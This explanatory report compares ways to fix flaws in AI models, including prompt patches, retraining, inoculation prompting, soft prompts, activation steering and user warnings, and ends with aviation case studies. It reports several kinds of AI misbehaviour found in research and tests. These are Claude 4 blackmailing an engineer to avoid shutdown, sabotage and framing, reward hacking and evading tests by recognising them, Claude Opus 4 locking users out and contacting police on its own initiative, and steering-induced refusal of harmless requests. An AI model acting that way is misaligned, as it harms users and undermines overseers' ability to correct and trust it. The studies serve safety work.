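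Average compliance is harder to interpret for instructions against flattery, because the harm varies so much. A little undeserved praise for a poem does no harm, but agreeing with someone who is losing touch with reality might. Conversations with someone in that state are likely to be long and emotional, and both instructions and trained safeguards seem to weaken under those conditions. A developer could report 99% compliance overall and still be failing the few users for whom it matters most, so it would need to measure compliance in those conversations separately.

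Software agents need much higher reliability per action because they take many actions in a row to carry out a task. If an agent is told never to delete files without approval and complies 99.9% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of complying every time across 1,000 actions where the instruction applies. A deleted database may be impossible to restore, so for actions like this, denying the agent access is safer than relying on an instruction it usually follows.

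A model needs to refuse help with weapons or serious crime almost every time, and its average behavior with normal users is almost irrelevant here. People who want this help choose the wording, the conversation length and the number of attempts, and they need to succeed only once. An instruction can reduce accidental harm and casual misuse, but the evidence from jailbreaks gives no reason to rely on it against a determined user.

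## Does retraining remove a flaw more reliably?

Retraining can eliminate a flaw completely if the developer finds and removes the training examples that caused it. If the developer instead adds examples of better behaviour, the flaw often disappears in situations like those examples but remains in others. A retrained model can therefore fail in much the same way as a model with a prompt patch.

### Tracing a habit to its training data

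When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) attributes faults like this to the way developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one thing, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistakes. A chunk can also teach accidental associations. If most formally worded requests in the data come from a coding dataset, for example, the model may learn to answer formal wording with code.

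Haiku could plainly add 2 and 5, but small changes in wording determined whether it rejected the correct sum. Murray and colleagues asked it about 2+5=7 in about 60 wordings, 20 times each. It answered no every time to "Does 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". A developer who tested only the second wording would have missed the flaw.

The researchers built a search program called SURF to find such faults. It starts from a written description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model then writes roughly 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, such as being in Russian or about cars. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer for how clearly it shows the fault. Features of the prompts that led to high-scoring answers become more likely in the next round, and the search usually settles within 15 rounds.

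SURF found faults in every model the researchers tried, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained the words "invoice" and "voucher". When the researchers reworded the prompts, the faults generally still appeared tens of percent of the time. But these rates apply to prompts the search picked out, so ordinary users would see the faults much less often.

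Tracing a fault to its cause requires the training data, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish. Murray and colleagues therefore studied Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which released all of its post-training data. Tülu 3 tended to end its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase followed 93% of such problems in the training data, appearing in more than 100,000 examples. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the examples and retrained the model, the model never used it. When they left the phrase in some examples, how often the model used it depended on the mix of examples with and without it.

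Another of Tülu 3's habits was harder to fix, because it came from examples that taught something useful. If a user asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model would deny that he had. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims of this kind, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, but it had also learned to reject true ones. Removing those examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples in which the model accepted true claims. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Retraining had made the model better at telling true claims from false ones, whereas instructions did not reliably produce this kind of improvement in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests of refusals.

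To address the goblin problem, OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered its data. This approach requires finding the cause, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for Haiku's arithmetic.

Further training does not reliably remove such habits by itself. Ai2 published copies of Tülu 3 from three stages: after supervised fine-tuning, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some habits grew stronger between stages and others grew weaker, in ways that Murray and colleagues could not predict, but in general they did not disappear. One habit was pretending to run mathematical software the model could not access, especially when a problem contained LaTeX, a notation for formulas. This often led to wrong answers, yet it persisted after reinforcement learning on maths. Ai2 was not trying to remove these habits, so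 the result is weak evidence about training designed to do that.

The same researchers also tested instructions, by running SURF on Claude models with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them. The prompts greatly reduced the failures and made them harder to reproduce, but did not eliminate them.

Part of that effect may not come from the prompts' content. When the researchers placed sample conversations before Tülu 3's invention questions, false denials fell well below their usual rate, even when the samples showed the model rejecting inventions. Their explanation is that Tülu 3 had learned the habit on short questions with no text before them, so any added text made the situation less familiar. A developer testing a patch should therefore also try neutral text of the same length. Otherwise, the developer may attribute the effect to the wording when any paragraph would have had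 it.

### When training fixes only the test

Deleting examples doesn't help when a flaw comes from something missing in the training. In fictional scenarios, for example, Anthropic's Claude 4 would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in these scenarios the model was acting by itself with access to tools. Without relevant training, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves.

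The researchers first generated scenarios similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on more and better-written transcripts reduced it to about 1%.

But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call it risky because the developer loses a test that used to reveal the problem while most of the problem remains. Anthropic had used the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had changed its methods.

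Training on reasons worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Claude is under no pressure in these conversations and has no tools, so they look very different from the tests. A model trained on three million tokens of this material (tokens are the pieces of words that models process) did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and it also did best in the audit. The quality of the explanations mattered too. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

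In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. A goblin habit would presumably count as narrow too. Blackmail was a symptom of a broader problem, so Anthropic learned little about the rest of that problem by suppressing it. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards that. Instructions have the most mixed record on this kind of flaw.

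Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies the inner workings of models and has investigated several cases in which Claude misbehaved, so it sees more of the failures than most people do.

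The most encouraging evidence for retraining comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train away ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one specialised chip. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

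This is compatible with Lindsey's view. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measured well, and asked whether a fix for deception would also reduce deception elsewhere. Changing a model's character is a much larger task. But the study suggests that the training run itself can be cheap once a developer knows how to measure the fault.

It is difficult to measure whether retraining has removed a flaw, because training can also affect the measurement. METR has warned that penalising visible cheating may teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers altered its activations to weaken that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This only partly solved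 the problem, so the true rate may be higher. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests may have helped the model recognise them, but neither source establishes that.

### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

Some methods use instructions during training so that the finished model doesn't need them. In context distillation, a developer writes a system prompt that produces the desired behaviour and has the model answer many requests with that prompt in place. The developer then deletes the prompt from the transcripts and trains the model on what is left. The model learns to give the same kind of answer without the prompt.

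Kutasov and colleagues used this procedure to improve their transcripts. One of their prompts told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty and oppose deception. The model had already behaved well in the earlier transcripts, but with the prompt it also discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the new transcripts, with the prompt removed, cut misbehaviour on the tests to about 3%, compared with 15% after training on transcripts written without the prompt. The 3% figure is for the best of several prompts, so a developer's first attempt might do less well.

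Context distillation can train the effect of a prompt patch into the model itself, so that the fix reaches every business using the model. But it can only pass on behaviour that the prompt produces. If an instruction works in short conversations and fails in long ones, the long training transcripts will contain the failures unless the developer filters them out.

Inoculation prompting asks for the bad behaviour during training. It is meant for training data that teaches something useful along with something unwanted, such as working code that cheats on its tests. The developer adds a sentence to each training prompt that requests the unwanted part, such as an instruction to write code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs. The developer then trains the model on the unchanged answers and leaves the sentence out when people use the model. This probably works because the instruction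 already makes the model more likely to cheat, so training does less to make cheating its default.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried it on small open models in four settings.

| What the training data taught | Unwanted part | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Solving programming problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | More correct solutions and less cheating; with two of four instructions, the model did better than before training |
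| Solving maths problems | Telling users they are right | Less agreement with wrong answers for most instructions that presented the user as correct |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambience | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Insulting people | Less harassment with four of five instructions |

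Wichers and colleagues also compared inoculation directly with prompt patches. They trained some models on the flawed data without inoculation, which taught the models the flaw, and then added an instruction against it when they used the models. On the programming problems, every inoculation instruction they tried on the main model beat this patch. On the maths problems, they tried seven patches warning the model that the user might be wrong, and the best of them reduced sycophancy only slightly.

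How well inoculation works depends on the wording of the instruction. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked on the maths problems, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, so developers can use this to choose among them. Adding the instruction to data that did not contain the flaw mostly did no harm, but on the Reddit data it made the model worse at following instructions.

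These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, and a developer has to apply the method before the model learns the flaw. It can't repair a model that people are already using, so it doesn't replace the first prompt patch, but using it in later training could make a second patch unnecessary.

### Patches made of numbers

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, propose a method between prompting and retraining. Their patch is a soft prompt, a prefix of trained numbers like those Petrov and colleagues tested, which leaves the model's weights fixed. For Llama 2 7B, a 50-token patch adds 0.003% to the model's size, so a developer could send it to customers as a small file.

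To make a patch, the developer needs a second model that already behaves more safely. The developer can start with a written instruction, such as one to generate safe responses, and convert it into numbers. Training then adjusts those numbers so that the flawed model imitates the safer model's answers. Next, the developer compares pairs of answers, one from each model, and adjusts the patch to make the safer answer more likely. Arif and colleagues found that imitation alone did little for safety, while the comparisons alone damaged the quality of the text.

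A written instruction to generate safe responses reduced toxic language only slightly, while the trained patch reduced it substantially. The written instruction also did little to reduce gender bias, whereas the patch came close to matching the safer model. The patches worked about as well as small add-ons to the weights that had about 200 times as many adjustable parameters. But the written instructions were only one sentence long, so a carefully developed system prompt might have narrowed the gap.

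A soft prompt is as easy to remove as an ordinary prompt patch, but people can't read it, so outsiders would have to infer its purpose from its effects. The method also requires an existing safer model, which makes it better suited to spreading a repair than to making one. Like other prefixes, a soft prompt can't be relied on to add a skill the model lacks.

### Damage close to the repair

Any repair can break something that used to work. Developers check for this by rerunning regression tests after each change, but a broad test can miss damage to behavior closely related to what was repaired.

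*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with edits to a model's activations, which push the model towards refusing dangerous requests while it runs, without changing its weights. The researchers collected jailbreaks that had worked on each model. For each jailbreak, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless requests that resembled it. Five of the harmless requests kept the jailbreak's structure and five reused its alarming words. A good repair would make the model refuse the harmful variants and still answer the harmless requests.

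The table shows some of the results for four editing methods on four small open models. The last column gives the change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Method | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless requests answered | Change on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAST | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | CAST | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.52 |
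| Gemma 3 4B | AST | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | AlphaSteer | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.88 |
| Mistral 7B | AdaSteer | 32.2% → 77.2% | 99.2% → 96.0% | −11.85 |

AST does heavy damage, as expected, because it pushes the model towards refusal on every request. CAST acts only when the activations match a certain pattern. On Llama, it left the MMLU score almost unchanged, but the model stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless requests. On Mistral, AdaSteer did little harm to similar requests but caused a large loss on MMLU. A developer needs both kinds of test, since checking only MMLU would have led them to approve CAST on Llama.

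Canesse and colleagues did not test retraining or written instructions, so their figures don't show that either would do as badly. But Tülu 3's denial of Franklin's lightning rod is the same kind of damage, and ordinary training caused it. Their test would work for any repair, since it needs only the flaw, close variants of it, and innocent requests that resemble it.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Cost and delay | Coverage | How to undo it | Main side effect or risk |
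|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | Hours to write; the model processes the extra text with every request | Products that include the line | Delete the line | It also applies to requests it doesn't suit |
| Removing the cause from the training data | The developer has to find the cause and train again | Every product that adopts the new model | Restore the old weights | The developer may delete useful lessons too |
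| Training on better behaviour, including context distillation | Preparing examples, then another round of training and testing | Every product that adopts the new model | Restore the old weights | The fix may hold only in situations like the examples |
| Inoculation prompting | A sentence added to each training prompt, before the flaw exists | Every product that adopts the new model | Train again without the sentence | Results depend heavily on the wording |
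| Soft prompt | A small training run, plus a safer model to imitate | Copies of the model on which someone installs it | Remove the file | Nobody can read what it does |
| Editing activations | No change to the weights, but the operator needs access to the model's internals | Copies that run with the edit | Switch it off | The model may refuse harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones |

Retraining has its clearest advantage in coverage, because businesses that use the API get the repair once they move to the new version.

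Retraining is harder to undo than an instruction, because restoring the old weights also gives up the update's other improvements. Finding side effects before release is therefore more important, and much of the delay in retraining comes from testing for them. The 30-minute training runs in the study by Chen and colleagues don't include the work of checking and releasing a model that millions of people use.

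A developer can also use an instruction while it prepares the retraining, as Anthropic did with Claude's habit of saying "certainly". It then has to test the new model without the instruction, on requests unlike the training examples. If the instruction is still in the prompt during the test, a low failure rate could be due to either the instruction or the retraining.

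## Does telling people about a flaw protect them?

Usage guidance can be advice to businesses that build on a model, training for staff who use it, or warnings to the public. In experiments, general warnings that a model can make mistakes have had little or no effect. People seem to do better when they are told where the model tends to fail and can easily check its answers.

### Advice to developers

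In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described testing the model in scenarios where users were doing something seriously wrong. It gave the model access to a command line and put a phrase like "take initiative" in the system prompt. The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police, according to the passage Willison quotes. Anthropic recommended caution with instructions "that invite high-agency behavior in contexts that could appear ethically questionable".

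To follow this advice, a developer has to leave instructions like "take initiative" out of its prompt. That is an ordinary thing to tell a coding agent, so a developer who hasn't read the card has no reason to leave it out. One who has read the card still has to guess which situations the model might classify as wrongdoing. The advice also doesn't help with prompts that businesses wrote earlier and never revisited.

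Even people who look for such advice may not find it. Anthropic wrote in the same card that simple prompts could dramatically reduce some unwanted behaviours in Claude 4 models. On a forum for users of Lean, a proof-checking language, Roberts and Taucher (2025) tried to work out which prompts Anthropic meant. Taucher searched the card and found no specifics. Neither of them found the instruction Anthropic had tested against reward hacking, which told the model to write a general solution and report bad tests.

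Claude Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests much worse without the claude.ai system prompt, which makes Anthropic's advice to add safeguards to API system prompts more important. But there is little public evidence on how many businesses follow such advice. A model's developer could find out by checking a sample of its customers' system prompts, if its privacy terms allow that, or by comparing how often the flaw appears in different businesses' traffic.

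### How often current models guess

Invented facts, often called hallucinations, are the flaw that companies most visibly leave to users. When a model doesn't know something, it can decline to answer or guess, and a wrong guess may read just like a correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined.

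Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Other leading models guess far more often. The firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

A rate of 59% leaves out the questions the model got right, so it doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%. Its net score is 46, and if that is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered only about 10%. So even the most accurate model guesses on roughly two thirds of the questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so people will probably see fewer wrong answers in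 ordinary use.

The warnings users see don't reflect these differences. According to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, OpenAI first warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". OpenAI later added a line under the input box to tell users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information. This line no longer specifies a kind of error, and it would be equally true of a model that guesses 4% of the time and one that guesses 59% of the time.

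### Experiments on warnings

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were true, a third contained a subtle fabrication and a third a blatant one. About half the participants saw a warning modelled on OpenAI's early one with every answer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

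Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers presented an argument for the other and attributed it to ChatGPT. Only some of the students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes alongside the argument.

| Study | People compared | What the researchers counted | Without the warning | With the warning |
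|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 419 | Subtle inventions rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Nahar and colleagues | 419 | Blatant inventions rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |
| Bo and colleagues, reasoning | About 200 | Wrong advice rejected | 44% | 56% |
| Bo and colleagues, reasoning | About 200 | Right advice followed | 66% | 71% |
| Bo and colleagues, beans | About 200 | Unhelpful advice rejected | 39% | 47% |
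| Bo and colleagues, beans | About 200 | Helpful advice followed | 80% | 74% |
| Kıyak and colleagues | 186 | Diagnoses changed after ChatGPT disagreed | 15.3% | 15.9% |

The warning in the first experiment helped people spot inventions without making them doubt true answers. But people who saw it still failed to flag 43% of the blatant inventions, and they liked and shared false answers about as often as everyone else. The setting also favoured the warning, because two thirds of the answers were false and the researchers asked for an accuracy rating after each one. Participants therefore had more reason to look for errors than someone trying to get a job done.

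In the reasoning task, the reminder made people reject more wrong advice and accept slightly more right advice. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the change in the combined measure was. In the bean task, the reminder did not clearly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues also found that on the reasoning questions, people's confidence rose more when they had made the wrong choice about the advice than when they had made the right one. Users who check only when they feel unsure will therefore miss many errors.

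The warning had no clear effect on the medical students, but few of them were relying on ChatGPT. They gave its advice about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier studies, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The result is also consistent with the warning having halved or doubled the odds that a student changed a diagnosis. Because the cases fitted both diagnoses, a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake. "Warnings fail" is therefore too strong a title for this result.

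Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin conclude in their June 2026 review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures researchers have tried. In one experiment they describe, by Spearing and colleagues (2025), a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI generally but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

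### Why general warnings wear off

A warning only helps people who notice it, understand it and act on it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) summarises research showing that people who repeatedly see similar warnings start to treat them as background text. Todkar also surveyed 52 people and found that a disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much they said it had influenced them. That measure is doubtful, because participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, not far below the 3.40 from those who saw one in bold. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it.

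False alarms also teach people to ignore warnings, which Bo and colleagues call alarm fatigue. They expect disclaimers to work best on new users and in short interactions. Their experiment took most people about ten minutes, so they could not test how long the effect lasts.

A warning that appears under every answer probably becomes less effective as the model improves, because it is more often a false alarm. Suppose it takes two minutes to check an answer. If one answer in five is wrong, a user who checks every answer finds an error every ten minutes on average. If one in 200 is wrong, finding an error takes nearly seven hours, and few people would keep checking for that long. Yet each remaining error can do as much harm as before.

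Bo and colleagues also tried leaving out the final step of the calculation in the bean task, so that people had to work out GPT-4o's estimate themselves. This made them less likely to follow bad advice, but many also ignored good advice. The share who moved at all towards a helpful estimate fell from 91% to 67%.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers should be easier to warn than most people, since they have a professional duty to check what they file. In 2023, a judge fined two US lawyers $5,000 over a filing that contained fake citations from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. By 2025, a new database listed 116 cases.

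The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains that database. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had made up, usually fake citations, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

This is good evidence that a warning in the interface, heavy press coverage and the threat of a fine don't stop everyone. It is weaker evidence about lawyers, because in 29 of 50 decisions listed for mid-December 2025, the person at fault had no lawyer. It also can't show how often warnings fail, since it includes only people who didn't check and got caught. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to law firms, reports about one documented case per 41,000 US court cases since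 January 2023. But most of those court cases may have involved no AI research, and courts miss some fabrications. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he didn't think there were that many cases.

The numbers have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, they reduced the numbers after three years of warnings had failed to, although fines and experience may have contributed.

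Better models don't always lead to better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some using AI models and others using their usual sources. The models alone identified the relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. People using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no more often than the other group.

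### Does training help?

Judges sometimes order training for lawyers who file invented citations. In a case reported in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a judge wrote that ignorance of the risks of AI was no longer an excuse, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

Some lawyers have repeated the mistake after taking such courses. In December 2025, a federal court in Mississippi disqualified lawyers over an invented citation and identified five other cases in which the same firm or lawyer had admitted misusing AI. Charlotin notes that they had attended training. The same month, a New Jersey court imposed a $6,000 fine on a lawyer who had already been sanctioned in another case and claimed to have taken a course on generative AI. These cases show that training can fail, but lawyers who avoided the mistake because of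 training would not appear in the database.

Doctors remain vulnerable to AI errors even after much longer training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour programme on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned them either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in them. Those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Every participant had taken the programme, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

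Training could also aim to stop people from asking a model risky questions. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education and analysed results from 592 of them. The main outcomes were whether people intended to ask ChatGPT about lower-risk and higher-risk health problems. Discouraging risky questions is a sensible goal for training, but these outcomes don't measure whether people notice a wrong answer once they have asked.

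### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to include warnings in some of their medical answers, separate from any notice in the interface. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that the share of language models' answers to medical questions containing a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

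Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies might be dropping disclaimers to win users' trust and increase usage. The figures don't establish this motive, because later training could have removed the disclaimers as a side effect of making answers more direct.

A warning that a model writes is a learned behaviour, so it can disappear when a company updates the model, without anyone deciding to delete it. If the disclaimers were generic, the experiments above suggest that losing them did limited harm. But a warning inside an answer can address the user's specific question, which a fixed line under the input box can't. The study recommends mandatory disclaimers that adapt to the severity of the case and the type of question.

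### Warnings that worked better

Telling people about a system's specific weaknesses has had more promising results. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people where an AI system tended to fail. This helped them catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three fields. A law firm might likewise benefit more from being told that a model often invents quotations from real cases than from being reminded that it can be wrong, because its staff would know what to check. The evidence for this approach is limited, and none of the studies in the review tested whether people are more careful with some kinds of content than with others.

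Links to sources also help, probably because they make answers easier to check. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader a way to check it.

Timing may matter too. Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely, or varying how it appears in the conversation. They also cite a classroom study in which a simple warning made students less likely to rely on incorrect guidance from a model. To warn people selectively, a company has to know when its model is likely to be wrong, and it has to update that knowledge with every new version. Otherwise, users may keep checking for an old weakness and miss a new one.

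## What happened when aircraft makers relied on procedures?

Warnings should work better on pilots than on people who use chatbots, because pilots train for emergencies, work from manuals and are legally required to obey operating limits. Investigators also study aviation failures in unusual detail, so the record shows how well instructions to people can make up for a fault left in a machine.

### Interim and terminating action

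When a type of aircraft turns out to be unsafe, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable rule under *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* of the US federal regulations. The directive identifies the affected aircraft, describes the fault, and specifies what the operator must do and by when. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also issues directives. Manufacturers send airlines service bulletins recommending work, but an airline can put this work off unless a regulator makes it compulsory.

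An airworthiness directive may require a repair, a repeated inspection or new text in the flight manual. The new text is binding too. The FAA explained in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023), a directive about 737 engines, that nobody may fly an aircraft without complying with the limits in its manual, and that airlines must give their pilots any changes to it.

Interim action is a temporary measure that lets aircraft keep flying until a permanent repair, called the terminating action, is available. For example, an airline might have to inspect a bracket every 500 flights until it fits a stronger one. Fitting the new bracket is the terminating action because it ends the duty to inspect. Interim action doesn't always come with a date for the repair, and some directives never get a terminating action.

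### The DC-10's cargo door

The cargo doors of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 opened outwards, so the air pressure inside pushed against the latches. An electric motor closed the latches around rollers on the door sill. A worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a pin behind each latch and closed a small vent door. If the latches were not fully closed, the pins would not fit and the handle was supposed to jam.

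On 12 June 1972, a ramp worker in Detroit had trouble closing the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 and forced the handle down with his knee. At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the door came off. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold partly collapsed the cabin floor above it, damaging the control cables that ran through the floor. The pilots lost control of the tail engine and most of their rudder control, but they landed safely. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries. In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, blamed the improperly engaged latches and a design that "permitted the door to be apparently closed" when it was not locked.

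McDonnell Douglas already knew that the latch motors could fail, because three airlines had told it. Two weeks before the accident, it had issued a service bulletin recommending thicker wiring for the motors. But the company gave flight delays as the reason, so airlines had no cause to treat the work as urgent. American Airlines had not yet done it, and no directive required it to.

The NTSB recommended a lock that would physically prevent the handle from closing unless the pins were in place, and vents that would keep the floor from collapsing. According to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, the FAA drafted a directive but never released it. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that the agency instead reached "a gentleman's agreement" that let the manufacturer make its own fix in its own time. A cargo door had also blown off during certification tests in 1970.

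McDonnell Douglas issued two more bulletins within a month. One added a small window so workers could see whether a pin was in place, along with placards explaining how to check. The other changed the lock to make the handle much harder to force. In late June, Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, warned his superiors in a memo that more doors would open in flight and that aircraft would be lost unless the design changed. Convair's management decided that it was not responsible for telling McDonnell Douglas, which it assumed already knew, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*.

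On 3 March 1974, the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 came off shortly after takeoff from Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. The factory's records showed that workers had carried out all three bulletins on this aircraft, but they had not completed the change to the lock. The baggage handler who closed the door had learned that it was safe once the handle was down and the vent door was shut, but on this aircraft he could do both without locking it. He couldn't read the placard, which was in English and Turkish. Someone else was responsible for looking through the window, but nobody did.

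The crash is evidence against relying on placards and on voluntary repairs that nobody verifies. If the factory had done the work that its records listed as complete, the handler probably couldn't have closed the handle, whether or not he could read the placard.

Three days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to make all three modifications immediately and to have a flight crew member check every cargo door before each flight. The later text of this order, *AD 74-08-04* (1975), required the windows and placards before an aircraft could fly again. *AD 74-12-07* (1974) also gave airlines until 1 December 1974 to make further design changes, including to the vent doors. The FAA had not made these measures compulsory in the nearly 21 months after Windsor.

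### The 737 MAX and its missing manual page

Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, this tends to raise the nose. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again seconds after the pilots corrected it.

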